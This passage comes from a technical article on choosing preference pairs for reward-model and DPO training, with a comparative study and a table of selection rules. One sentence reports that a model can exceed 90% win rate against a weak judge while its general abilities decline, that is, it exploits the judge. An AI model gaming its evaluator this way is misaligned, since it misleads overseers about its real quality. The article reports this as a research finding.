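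Better pairs account for only part of the tenfold saving. The system also updates the reward model and the language model after every batch, and adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents performance from collapsing later. The labels came from a larger reward model that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people disagree or have cyclic preferences.

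A separate reward model could reconcile the conflicting advice about gaps. Developers can label the pairs that teach the reward model the most and train the language model on unlabelled pairs with large gaps. With DPO, the same pairs have to serve both purposes. In the version of the online system without guided exploration, the language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them at random. The language model then trains on that pair and on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16. Asghari and colleagues also tried to train without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

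Other evidence suggests that active selection often isn't worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. It raised win rates little or not at all compared with random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

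Differences in the responses may explain why the approach that succeeded in ActiveUltraFeedback appears to fail here. Oh and colleagues drew all the candidates for a prompt from the model in training, and these probably differ much less in quality than ActiveUltraFeedback's responses, which came from 30 models of very different sizes. Their rule also relied on DPO's implied reward, which may predict quality less well than a trained reward model. They tested only this rule, so an exploration bonus or a better estimate of uncertainty might still help.

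Active selection did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, random pairs reduced its average score on general tests by about 10 to 12 percentage points, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average hardly changed. In the same study, a model's win rate could exceed 90% with a weak judge while its general abilities deteriorated. A selection rule that looks efficient by win rate alone may therefore be helping the model exploit the judge.

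### Choosing a rule for each goal

The table matches each goal to a rule that the theory or experiments support. The last column gives the condition most likely to fail in practice.

| Goal | Suitable rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Serve live users well while learning | A low-regret rule such as Double Thompson Sampling, with questions only when the better response is unclear | Poor responses have a real cost |
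| Find the best item on a fixed list with paid judges | Active Ranking, or Borda pruning if the budget is small | The Borda winner is the right target |
| Keep the ranking independent of the algorithm's choices | Random opponents from a fixed distribution, with a score only for the item the algorithm chose | Each item can take part in many comparisons |
| Avoid very poor answers to any prompt | AE-Borda | Annotators roughly share one reward function |
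| Fine-tune with DPO on few labels | DRTS or DeltaUCB | The pool contains both strong and weak responses |
| Fine-tune with DPO on no labels | A large model's responses over a much smaller one's | The large model is better at the task |
| Fine-tune with IPO or SimPO on many labels | Random pairs | The budget is large enough |
| Train a general reward model | Random pairs from a varied pool, then near-ties | Small differences in quality matter |
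| Order all the labels in one batch | The design that minimises tr(I × Σ⁻¹) | Training moves the model only a little |
| Train online on one model's responses | Random pairs, or exploration guided by an ensemble if labels are expensive | The ensemble's uncertainty is meaningful |
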